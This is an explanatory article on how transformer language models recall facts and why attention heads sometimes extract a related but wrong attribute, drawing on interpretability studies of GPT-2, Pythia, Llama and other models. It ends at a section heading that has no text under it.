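# Attention heads that extract the wrong attribute in factual recall

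## How does a language model recall a fact, and what is an extraction failure?

A language model is a neural network that takes a string of words and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Because it has trained on a great deal of writing about the world, it can often correctly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu". Researchers call this factual recall when the answer comes from the model's parameters rather than from a document in the prompt. They split a fact into a subject (Barack Obama), a relation (city of birth) and an attribute (Honolulu).

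Sometimes the model answers Chicago. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce errors that come from what a model has learned about the subject. Chicago is where Obama made his career, his name and the city's occur together very often in training text, and Chicago is the right answer to some questions about him. The example is only an illustration, because the paper's data set asks for fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. It leaves out places because a city, a state and a country can all be fair answers.

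To find where inside a model the error arises when it answers Chicago instead of Honolulu, researchers usually start with an account of successful recall, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). Following that account requires some knowledge of the parts of a model and the tools used to study them.

### The parts that handle a fact

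The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into Piet, ro, Men and nea. Each token has a position in the prompt, and the model uses the last position to predict the next token.

At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a fixed vector for the token, and each layer adds two things to it:

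$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) picture the computation as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. For Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, the grid has 34 rows and each cell holds 2,560 numbers.

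The MLP, the feed-forward part of a layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. At the token "Obama", it can add information associated with Obama, but only attention can move information between positions, such as from "Obama" to the word "of" at the end of the prompt.

An attention head at the last position has to settle where it reads and what it copies. For the first, it compares a query, computed from the last position's vector, with a key computed from the vector at each position up to and including its own. It turns the match scores into attention weights, which sum to one. For the second, it passes each vector through two matrices of its own, $W_V$ and $W_O$, multiplies the result by the weight, and adds everything up. Cheang and colleagues write what all the heads $h$ in a layer carry from the subject's tokens $k$ to the last position as

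$$a_{\text{last}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k}\sum_{h} A_{\text{last},k}^{\ell,h}\,\bigl(x_{k}^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,h}\bigr)\, W_O^{\ell,h}$$

with $A$ for the attention weights. The weight alone says little about how much the head copies. If the transformed vector is short, a head can put most of its weight on "Obama" and contribute next to nothing, which is why Zahedi and colleagues weight each source token by the size of what it adds.

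After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by its unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A model that always outputs its most probable token will answer Chicago instead of Honolulu even if Chicago's logit is only slightly higher.

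### Instruments

The logit lens applies this last step early. It multiplies the vector at some position after, for example, layer 20 by the unembedding matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The result is approximate, and Geva and colleagues warn that it is least accurate in the early layers.

Zahedi and colleagues found that the logit lens can miss a word that affects the answer and can show one that has little or no effect on it. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the lens did not place the state among its top five words until layer 22 (the median over 25 prompts). But the state already affected the answer at layer 21. Replacing Texas with California in the Dallas vector at that layer, using a more refined lens, produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 such pairs. In later layers, Texas is also easy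 to read at the last position, but the same replacement there produced the new capital at most 8% of the time.

Direct logit attribution measures how much a single component contributes to a token's logit. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers added, so a token's logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step just before the end. A component with output $c$ adds roughly $u_t \cdot c$ to the logit of token $t$, where $u_t$ is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as projecting a single layer's output into the vocabulary. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also splits each head's contribution by the token it read from, and uses this to sort heads into subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads. The method counts only direct effects, so if a head writes something that a later MLP converts into the answer,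 the contribution is attributed to the MLP.

To find out whether a vector causes an output, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy an internal vector from one run into the other. Zahedi and colleagues used question-and-answer prompts ending with "Russia", to which Gemma-3-4B-it answers Moscow, and replaced the vector for "Russia" with the vector for "Japan" from a matching prompt. Replacing it at any layer up to 21 changed the answer to Tokyo. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed Moscow, because the later positions had already received the necessary information from the country's token. Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff.

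Attention knockout blocks attention between two positions without editing the vectors themselves. In every head of a layer, the researcher sets the score between the positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero, and then measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Information may already have passed between the positions in an earlier layer, through another token, so Geva and colleagues, who introduced the method in this form, block several neighbouring layers at once.

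### The three steps

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), both small even by 2023 standards. Their prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of facts phrased for completion, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They kept 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. Their account therefore describes successful recall, and applying it to errors requires separate evidence.

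The first step is enrichment. In the early and middle layers, information associated with the subject accumulates in the vector at the subject's last token, which is the only token in the name that can attend to all the others. At layer 22 of GPT-J, the logit lens decodes the vector for Joe Montana into football, NFL, quarterback and similar words. Geva and colleagues measured enrichment by collecting the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention a subject and counting how many of the lens's top 50 tokens were among them. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When they deleted the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position in GPT-2 XL, the share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they deleted attention outputs. The share measures association, not truth, so for Obama, Chicago would count as much as Honolulu.

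Next, the relation reaches the last position. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to chosen tokens, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, at later layers, in the middle and upper part of the network. Part of this second drop is unrelated to factual recall, because both models depend heavily on whichever token comes first in the prompt. When the first token was left unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was about 40%, and it still came at later layers than the largest drop from blocking the other words.

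In the third step, extraction, attention heads at the last position use the relation to bring over the attribute from the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction event whenever the top token in a layer's attention output to the last position, projected onto the vocabulary, matched the model's final prediction. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the subject cut the rate from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other words cut it to 31.5%, so extraction depends on both the subject and the question.

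Extraction also involves selection. At an extraction event, the attribute ranked first in the attention output by definition, but its average rank in the subject's own vector was 999.5, so the heads had raised it above hundreds of other candidates. The heads also depended on prior enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave them the subject's vectors from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Part of the knowledge seems to lie in the heads themselves. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's matrices on their own mapped a token of the subject to the attribute. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL connects iPod with Apple.

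That leaves nearly a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts with no extraction event. For some of these prompts, several layers may each add a small part of the answer without any single layer making it the top prediction, and the count would miss those cases.

Work on newer models has amended this account, mostly at its first step. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar interventions on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Early MLPs did most of the enrichment in the GPT models and in LLaMA-3.1-8B. In most Qwen models and in LLaMA-3.2-3B, deleting the early attention outputs also did severe damage. But their results are not all consistent. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, disrupting only the layer with the most concentrated effect shrank the effect on recall by 8% for attention and 84% for the MLP. Choe and colleagues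 think information can travel around a single blocked attention layer. This is plausible, but it leaves open how large a role attention plays in these models.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) adds that several layers can back each other up during enrichment. It also cites earlier work finding that when the relation follows the subject in the prompt, enrichment and extraction can also happen at the relation's tokens and the last position. A model may then retrieve Honolulu without extracting it from the vector at "Obama".

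Cheang and colleagues describe the end of the three-step process a little differently. In their summary, attention carries information about the subject to the last position in the middle layers, and the upper layers then pick out the attribute there. In the 2023 account, the attention heads do both at once. The handoff in Gemma-3-4B-it fits either version, because it shows when the later tokens stop needing the subject but not how much of the answer has been worked out when the information leaves the subject.

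### Extraction failure and the errors that resemble it

In an extraction failure, the vector at the subject's last token contains the correct attribute, but the heads that read it move another attribute to the last position more strongly, and the model outputs that one. For Obama, this would mean that his vector contains both Honolulu and Chicago, but Chicago has the higher logit at the end of the prompt.

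The model can also give the same wrong answer because of an enrichment failure, in which it never put Honolulu into Obama's vector, perhaps because the training text seldom linked the two. No change to the attention heads could then extract the right answer from that vector. This explanation is unlikely for a former president, but it may well be the usual one for an obscure footballer.

Honolulu may also have reached the last position and had the highest score there before the final layers lowered it. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) finds this kind of late suppression in GPT-2 small, where the final layer weakens the correct answer in factual prompts. The layer's attention heads mix in frequent tokens, and its MLP pushes the vector towards an average token of the training text. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) finds that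 neurons which lower the scores of particular tokens are densest in the last few layers of every model it examines, and cites earlier evidence that models can switch from a correct token to an incorrect one there. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives the clearest numbers, though for a different task, counting the letters in a word. It reports that in Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads remove about 9% of probability mass from the correct count, and the final MLP removes another 8%.

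In principle, the instruments above can distinguish these cases by tracking Honolulu through the layers. If it never appears at the subject's last token, enrichment failed. If it appears there but never leads at the last position, extraction failed. If it leads at the last position in layer 40 but no longer leads by layer 48, the final layers suppressed it.

In practice the first of these checks needs a threshold, because the logit lens ranks every token in the vocabulary and "holds the attribute" is a matter of degree. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, supply the rule that makes the distinction countable. For each wrong answer they take the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, read them with the logit lens, and note the best rank that the correct attribute reaches in any layer:

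$$\rho = \min_{\ell}\ \text{rank of the correct token in}\ m_s^{\ell}$$

They class the error as an extraction hallucination if $\rho$ is within the top 1% of the vocabulary, and as an enrichment hallucination otherwise. The cut-off is rank 320 for Llama-2 and rank 502 for Pythia and GPT-J. They chose it after finding that the vast majority of correctly answered queries meet it.

The rule is workable but cruder than the definition. It checks only the subject's token and the final output, so it also counts as an extraction hallucination any error in which the right answer reached the last position but was outranked in the final layers. It can also misclassify extraction failures as enrichment hallucinations. In GPT-2 XL's successful recalls, Geva and colleagues measured an average rank of 999.5, well outside the top 1% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The two figures are not strictly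 comparable, since Yu and colleagues take the best layer and look at MLP outputs instead of the whole vector, and a few very poor ranks can distort an average. Still, attention heads evidently can extract an attribute that the logit lens ranks low, so the right answer may have been available for extraction in an error classed as an enrichment hallucination.

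## What do individual attention heads copy out of the subject?

For Chicago to beat Honolulu, something has to raise its score at the last position. In the three-step account, the heads use the relation to pick one attribute from the subject's vector, so they should copy a wrong attribute only when that selection fails. But in *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found heads in Pythia-2.8b, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model from 2023, that copy the same attributes from a subject whatever the prompt asks about it. They do this even when the model answers correctly, so attributes that are true of the person but don't answer the question are a normal by-product of recall.

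### Splitting a head's effect by source

Chughtai and colleagues apply direct logit attribution to each position that a head reads, not just to the head as a whole. Leaving out the rescaling steps, the part that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ adds to the logit of token $t$ by reading position $k$ is

$$d_{k}^{\ell,h}(t) = A_{\text{last},k}^{\ell,h}\;\; u_t \cdot \bigl(x_{k}^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,h} W_O^{\ell,h}\bigr)$$

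A head's contribution to a logit can be split by the tokens it reads, then summed separately over the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. In the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 of layer 22 (L22H15) adds 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" by reading the name and 1.03 by reading "plays the sport of".

Two heads can raise "basketball" for different reasons, so Chughtai and colleagues also track two sets of attributes, which they had GPT-4 draft and then pruned by hand. The set $S$ holds everything that is true of the subject under any relation. The set $R$ holds everything that correctly completes the same relation for some subject. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", $S$ includes NBA, Lakers and USA, $R$ includes tennis, golf and football, and both include basketball. A head that raises basketball together with NBA and Lakers is responding to the subject,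 while one that raises it together with tennis and golf is responding to the relation.

They sort the heads by comparing how much each head adds to the correct answer from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens, averaged over all the subjects for one relation. If the subject average is more than ten times the relation average, the head is a subject head for that relation. If the relation average is more than ten times the subject average, it is a relation head. Otherwise it is a mixed head. They admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary, and a head with a ratio of nine to one counts as mixed. Because they sort the heads separately for each relation, the same head can be a different type for a different relation.

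### Subject heads and misfiring

L22H17, the narrowest subject head in the study, extracts basketball and closely related terms such as NBA, but no other sport. It attends very strongly to basketball players' names, whatever the relation, and less to the names of other athletes. L17H2 is broader and extracts countries, their cities and their currencies.

To see what such a head would copy from any subject, Chughtai and colleagues set its attention on the subject's last token to one, applied the head's matrices to the enriched vector there, and read off the top-ranked tokens. L21H9 gave basketball for Michael Jordan, soccer for David Beckham and tennis for Roger Federer. It gave no sport for Stephen Hawking, and "fight" for the Colosseum. L17H2 gave USA and Chicago for Jordan, and England and London for Hawking. L18H14, a subject head for the relation "is a professor at the university of",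 gave Cambridge for Hawking, and Chicago and Illinois for Jordan, although Jordan is not a professor.

Some of these readings are not true of the subject. For the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, L16H12 ranked "Swedish" and "Sweden" above "Danish". For Michael Jordan, L17H17 gave "Jordan" and "Nile", apparently because his surname is also the name of a country.

A head that extracts one attribute can contribute to errors when the prompt asks for another. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan is from the country of", a sport head still adds a significant amount to the logit for "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring, although the head does the same thing for Jordan on every prompt and its output is only a mismatch for this question.

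A few subject heads depend on which relation the prompt is about. L17H2 attends more strongly to the subject when the requested attribute is a country or a city, so the relation affects how much the head copies but not what its matrices would extract. Geva and colleagues described a similar dependence. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all involving countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their data.

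The extra attributes appear in the model's final ranking. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", football comes first and quarterback fifth. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top three are France, Belgium and Paris. For "Michael Jordan plays in the league called the", United States comes seventh. But the highest-ranked wrong answers generally come from $R$, and those from $S$ alone tend to rank lower.

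### Relation heads, mixed heads and MLPs

A relation head attends to the words of the question and raises the scores of many of the answers they allow. L13H31 does this for both sports and countries. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the strongest relation head mainly raises the scores of games, roles and genres. Soccer ranks sixth, tennis ninth and basketball, the correct answer, thirty-first. The head also raises the scores of other things one can play, such as the violin.

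Relation heads attend mainly to the relation, so their output should hardly depend on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues tested this with activation patching, taking the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject and putting them into a prompt about another subject with the same relation. Average performance did not drop for sports, but one of their two measures fell slightly for countries.

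Mixed heads draw on both the relation and the subject. In the Jordan prompt, L22H15 adds slightly more to "games" (1.08) than to "basketball" (1.03) from the relation. It adds another 0.40 to "basketball" from the name, which puts "basketball" ahead overall, 1.43 to 1.35. L23H22 works similarly for countries, favouring Italy for the Colosseum and India for the Taj Mahal. L26H8 is less reliable. It strongly favours French and Paris for the Eiffel Tower, but it also favours Paris, much more weakly, for the Taj Mahal.

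The relation part of a mixed head often favours the correct answer, which would be odd if that part drew only on the words of the question. Chughtai and colleagues think that information about the subject has already moved onto the relation's tokens before the head reads them. When they blocked the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject, the correct answer's rank in the relation part worsened by an average of 167 places over 18 cases. But one case accounts for nearly all of that, and the other 17 worsened by about nine places on average.

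The evidence is clearer in Pythia-6.9B, a larger model in the same family. Its head L26H6 attends only to the relation's tokens, yet extracts basketball for Jordan and soccer for Beckham. When attention from those tokens to the subject is blocked, the head extracts the same set of sports for every player. So a relation head in this model can carry information about the subject, which it gets from the relation's tokens after they have attended to the subject.

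The fourth mechanism is the MLPs at the last position. Their combined output over all layers raises the logits of many members of $R$ without favouring the correct one. For the Eiffel Tower's country, their top tokens are Niger, the start of Burkina Faso, and Georgia. This pattern hardly changes with the subject. Chughtai and colleagues studied only this effect, and they don't explain how the MLPs' output also depends on the subject for some relations.

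### Why a head that does not depend on the question still helps

A head that raises the logit for basketball when the question is about Jordan's nationality still helps on average, because contributions from different components add up. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the subject heads add 3 to the logit of every attribute in $S$, and that the relation heads and MLPs add 3 to the logit of every attribute in $R$. When the question is about sport, basketball gets 6, while NBA and tennis get 3 each. When the question is about nationality, USA gets 6, while basketball and France get 3 each. Neither group of components singles out the answer on its own, but the answer is the only attribute that both groups raise. After the softmax, its lead of 3 makes it about 20 times as probable as any one of the others.

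Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif and illustrate it with a test for divisibility by 6. One component adds 1 to "true" if a number is even, another adds 1 to "true" if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias adds 1.5 to "false". The sum gives the right answer for every number, although each component alone is wrong about many. For example, 12 scores 2 for "true", which exceeds the bias of 1.5, while 8 scores only 1 and is classified as false.

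They also suggest why training would produce this design. Several shallow routes may be easier to learn than one route that first identifies the question and then looks up the answer. Raising the scores of a few wrong tokens adds little to the training loss as long as the right one is clearly ahead. This is speculation that they did not test.

They measured how much each mechanism contributes. The first column of figures below gives each mechanism's share of the correct answer's final logit over the whole data set, leaving out several components that lowered it. The other two columns show how much the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability) rose for one relation when they removed a mechanism's direct effect on the logits. They removed only the direct effect because later layers tend to compensate for a component that is deleted outright.

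| Mechanism | Share of the correct logit | Rise in loss, "plays the sport of" | Rise in loss, "is in the country of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | 17% | 250% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 254% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 346% | 375% |
| MLPs | 30% | 483% | 207% |

For sports, the loss starts at 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 51% for the correct answer. That probability would fall to about 45% without the subject heads and about 9% without the relation heads. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that removing any mechanism does significant harm, but the 17% rise in loss from removing the subject heads for sports and the 11% rise from removing the relation heads for questions about a food's main nutrient are small compared with the other increases. The importance of the subject heads varies a great deal with the relation.

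The explanation also assumes that the correct answer is the only attribute in both sets, but for Obama's birthplace, Chicago is in both too. It is in $S$ because it is one of his attributes, and in $R$ for "was born in the city of" because many other people were born there. Adding the two groups together would raise both Chicago and Honolulu, and the top answer would be whichever the heads copy more strongly. Pythia-2.8b shows a similar pattern for "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", ranking Manchester first and Cambridge, where Turing studied, second.

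*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with more than one right answer. In the final layers, attention raises the logits of all three answers, and the one due next gets the highest logit. Most heads in those layers raise some tokens and lower others. This makes the suppressing components that Chughtai and colleagues left out of their shares look more important, because a model could keep Chicago behind Honolulu by lowering Chicago's logit.

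### What the Pythia study can show about errors

Chughtai and colleagues wrote the 106 prompts in the main data set by hand. The prompts cover ten relations, some with as few as six subjects. Each fact needed a single answer that could be identified from its first token, so most of the relations concern sports, countries, cities and similar categories. They also found that the model knows few facts about any one person. It links Jordan very strongly with basketball and much more weakly with his other attributes, which makes him a good subject for showing misfiring but perhaps not a typical one.

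The study kept a prompt only if the correct answer was among the model's ten highest logits, and in most cases it was first. The results therefore explain why NBA or Paris also ranks high when the model is right or nearly right. They do not show a subject head raising a wrong attribute above the correct one, but that would happen whenever the subject heads added more to the logit for basketball than the whole model added to the logit for USA.

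The method also suits short prompts better than long ones. In a long prompt, intermediate tokens can hold information about the subject, and a split by source would then credit that information to the wrong words. Chughtai and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis for two relations, sport and country, on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which date from 2019 to 2023. They found all three types of head in each model.

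### Specialisation by domain

Some subject heads copy sports and others copy countries, which suggests that heads specialise by topic. Chughtai and colleagues checked this on 10,000 CounterFact prompts by listing the tokens that each important head raised most. The heads do specialise, but not in neat categories. L21H9, the sport head that gave tennis for Federer, also raises words for beer, guns and the stock market. L18H25 seems to specialise in transport and consumer goods, yet it ranks among the most important mixed heads for the sport and country prompts, apparently because golf, swimming and track are words for both sport and transport.

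Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, studied how attention heads specialise in the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and in Pythia-6.9B. Their prompts set a stored fact against a false statement, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". They sorted the prompts by the kind of answer required and measured how far each head favoured the true word or the false one. In GPT-2, the important heads mattered in every category, to varying degrees. In Pythia-6.9B, heads differed much more sharply between categories. L20H18 favoured the true word when the answer was a location or a language and did little when it was an organisation, while L21H7 did the reverse. L24H5 favoured the true word in some categories and the false one in others, so its overall average was close to zero and earlier studies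 could easily have missed it.

The kind of answer mattered far more than the kind of subject, which fits the idea that a head specialises in what it writes. But these heads may not be extracting attributes at all. When Campregher and colleagues put the true statement in the prompt instead of the false one, strengthening the heads that had favoured the truth made the models less accurate. With the heads' attention increased tenfold, Pythia-6.9B answered correctly less than 70% of the time. The heads mostly suppress the repetition of words already in the prompt, whether true or false. The study therefore shows domain specialisation in a task related to extraction, in a model from 2023. The researchers say they would need to test more sizes of one model family to confirm that specialisation grows with size.

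*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies heads that make a model favour a distracting word in the prompt. Separate searches for different relations returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a common part that works for all the relations. The paper models each set as that common part plus a part shared by related relations, a part specific to the relation, and a remainder that depends on factors such as prompt wording. If extraction heads behave similarly, a search for "the birthplace heads" will also find heads that have little to do with birthplaces, so a head that looks specialised may not be.

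### Heads that carry stored facts in newer models

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) studied extraction in three newer models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it. They separated parametric heads, which carry stored facts, from in-context heads, which process text in the prompt. To do this, they traced how much each head contributed to the answer when the model answered correctly from memory and when it followed a passage containing a false answer. They classified the 100 heads that leaned most towards the first setting as parametric and the 100 that leaned most towards the second as in-context.

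Both groups affect the answers. In the Llama model, removing the 20 strongest heads of the relevant group cut performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting and data set, while removing random heads barely changed it. Removing parametric heads had little effect on answers drawn from a passage, but removing in-context heads also hurt answers from memory, perhaps because some in-context heads process the question itself.

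Their next experiment bears on relation-agnostic extraction. They gave a model the start of a sentence about one person, such as "John Backus was born in", and saved the parametric heads' outputs at the last token. Then they inserted these outputs into a question about someone else, such as "what is the occupation of Helena Bonham Carter?" Llama's answer was "computer scientist", which is right for Backus. The saved outputs came from a prompt about his birthplace, yet they contained enough information about him to produce his occupation. Similarly, when they inserted outputs from "Linus Torvalds was born in" into a question about where Chris Carter studied, Gemma's answer was the University of Helsinki, which is right for Torvalds.

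Over the whole test set, the transplanted outputs brought out the first person's attribute with a recall score, out of 100, of 38.8 in Llama, 44.0 in Mistral and 34.8 in Gemma, compared with 6.7 to 13 for outputs from random heads. This confirms in models from 2024 that the heads deliver more about a person than is needed to answer the prompt. It is weaker evidence about how they do so, because Kahardipraja and colleagues tuned the strength of the outputs to get the best result, doubling them for Llama and tripling them for Gemma, and left the later layers running. The heads may have delivered a general description of Backus, from which those layers worked out the occupation. By contrast, a subject head in Pythia-2.8b writes "basketball" more or less directly.

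In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2, Llama-type and Phi models further on biographies of invented people and tracked a similar trio of head types, which they call mover, relation and mixture heads. The middle and later layers learned to extract facts before the lower layers learned to enrich the subjects. Ou and colleagues also suggest that models recall rarely mentioned facts poorly because their representations of the subject are weak, rather than because of limits in the circuits that read them.

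Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, build directly on the split by source token. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They trained a linear classifier to tell which of five relations a sentence expressed, using only what the heads wrote at the position just before the answer. The classifier was right about 90% of the time with each head's whole output, and about 65% of the time with only the part each head had read from the subject's last token. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

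If the heads copied the same things from a subject whatever the question, the subject part should contain no information about the question, and 65% seems too high for that. Part of it can be explained without the heads copying selectively. Different relations tend to go with different kinds of subject, so a classifier can often guess the relation from whether the subject is a person or a place. The prompts also showed the model the whole sentence, with blanks for the names, before it reached the subject, so the subject's vector could already reflect the relation. In Pythia's prompts the question came after the name, so the subject's vector could not reflect it in this way. Still, the gap between 65% and 90% means that much of the information about the question in the heads' output comes from tokens other than the subject's last one.

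## How does the question select one attribute, and when does a related one win?

Because the model adds up what its heads and MLPs write, Chicago can beat Honolulu without any component doing anything unusual.

### The arithmetic of a wrong answer

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen for the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Each entry is the amount a component adds to an attribute's logit.

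| Component | Chicago | Honolulu | Democrat | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MLPs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Probability among the four | 71% | 26% | 1% | 2% |

The subject heads raise Democrat because Obama is a Democrat, but the other components add nothing because Democrat is not a city. Paris gains from the relation heads and the MLPs but not from the subject heads. Only Chicago and Honolulu gain from both the subject heads and the other components. Chicago ends up one logit ahead of Honolulu, which makes it $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable after the softmax.

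Only the difference within each row matters for the choice between the two cities. Chicago's lead is

$$\underbrace{(3-1.5)}_{\text{subject heads}}+\underbrace{(2-1)}_{\text{relation heads}}+\underbrace{(0.5-2)}_{\text{mixed heads}}+\underbrace{(1-1)}_{\text{MLPs}}=1$$

The mixed heads favour the birthplace, Honolulu, but the other components favour Chicago by more. If the mixed heads added 3.5 to Honolulu instead of 2, Honolulu's total would be 7 and it would win with about 61%, against 37% for Chicago. Deleting the subject heads would also correct the answer, because Honolulu would then lead by 4 to 3.5. Since either change would fix the error, the wrong answer alone doesn't show which component is too strong or too weak.

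In the example, the subject heads supply 46% of Chicago's logit, far more than their average share in Pythia-2.8b. Their importance also varies by question. *Summing Up the Facts* reports that for "plays in the league called the", removing the subject heads' direct effect raised the loss by 170%, while removing the relation heads' direct effect raised it by 97%. For "is a professor at the university of", the increases were 128% and 503%. The additive account suggests that errors like Chicago should be more common for the league question, where the subject heads matter more, but the paper doesn't compare error rates.

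### Attributes that fit both the subject and the question

In this example, Democrat is only in $S$ (true of the subject) and Paris is only in $R$ (fits the relation), so each gets about half the support of an attribute in both sets. Wrong answers should therefore mostly be attributes in both sets, such as the other cities in Obama's life.

This is an inference from the additive account, and *Summing Up the Facts* doesn't test it. The paper's rankings of losing answers give only weak, mixed evidence. Alan Turing's runner-up, Cambridge, fits the prediction. For Stephen Hawking, a professor at Cambridge, the next three universities are Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford, in that order. Oxford, where he took his first degree, is the only one of the three with a clear place in both sets, yet it ranks last. All three are British, so the model may be raising the scores of universities associated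 with Hawking's country.

A proper test needs a complete list of what a model has learned about each subject, so that a researcher can tell where each wrong answer came from. The easiest way to get such a list is to train a model from scratch on invented facts.

### Selecting from a stack of stored answers

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer models on 4,096 invented subjects and up to 16 relations. For each relation, they randomly matched subjects with answers, one to one, so no fact helped to predict another. All the relations used the same pool of 4,096 answers.

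They first proved that a model can solve this task by storing all of a subject's answers in the subject's own vector. In their construction, the vector consists of one block per relation, and each block contains a code for the answer to that relation. Obama's vector would have a birthplace block containing Honolulu, a party block containing Democrat, and so on. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vector needs a length of

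$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount for each relation.

Ravfogel and colleagues give two ways for the question to then select one block. In the first, a small MLP filters the blocks. Its neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so a strong negative signal can silence every block except the one the relation selects. The second uses no MLP, only $R$ attention heads, where $R$ is the number of relations. Each head is just wide enough to carry one block. As with L17H2 in Pythia-2.8b, the question can affect what these heads copy from the subject only by changing how strongly each one attends to it.

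Ravfogel and colleagues found that training produced models similar to the MLP construction. For each relation, a linear map could read the answer out of the subject's vector almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the map. When they edited the vector to swap the answer to one relation, the model gave the new answer to that question and mostly kept its answers to the others. They also froze the trained MLP and used the linear maps to write a new set of invented facts into the subjects' vectors. The frozen MLP answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, so it had learned to select by relation and was not storing the facts.

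With 16 relations, vectors of length 128 were enough for perfect recall. Ravfogel and colleagues then trained models with vectors too short to hold everything and classified every error.

| Vector length | Accuracy | Errors that give the same subject's answer to another relation | Median rank of the correct answer, when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| 32 | 13% | 81% | 13 |
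| 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| 64 | 99% | 70% | 2 |

A random wrong answer would be one of the subject's other 15 answers only 0.37% of the time. At length 48, the model gave 36% of its probability to the correct answer and 34% to the subject's other answers, so its output was a mixture of everything stored about the subject. The mixing depended on how the model had learned to store the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also fixed the subjects' vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the model. In a version with about the same accuracy (55%), 39% of the wrong answers were other answers for the same subject, less than half the share in the original model.

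These errors resemble answering Chicago, since the model answers a different question about the right subject, but they test only half of the prediction. Every answer in the pool is a possible answer to every relation, so the data has no equivalent of Democrat, which belongs to the subject but can't be a birthplace. The experiment shows that wrong answers can come overwhelmingly from the subject's own attributes, but not whether they would also fit the question in a model that distinguishes cities from parties.

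The errors also occur in a different place than in the Obama example. Attention was uniform in these models, so it carried the whole subject vector forward and the MLP failed to select the right part. Ravfogel and colleagues leave testing on pretrained models to future work. They also note that their data leave out the types, correlations and very unequal frequencies of real facts.

### Linear maps from a subject to its answers

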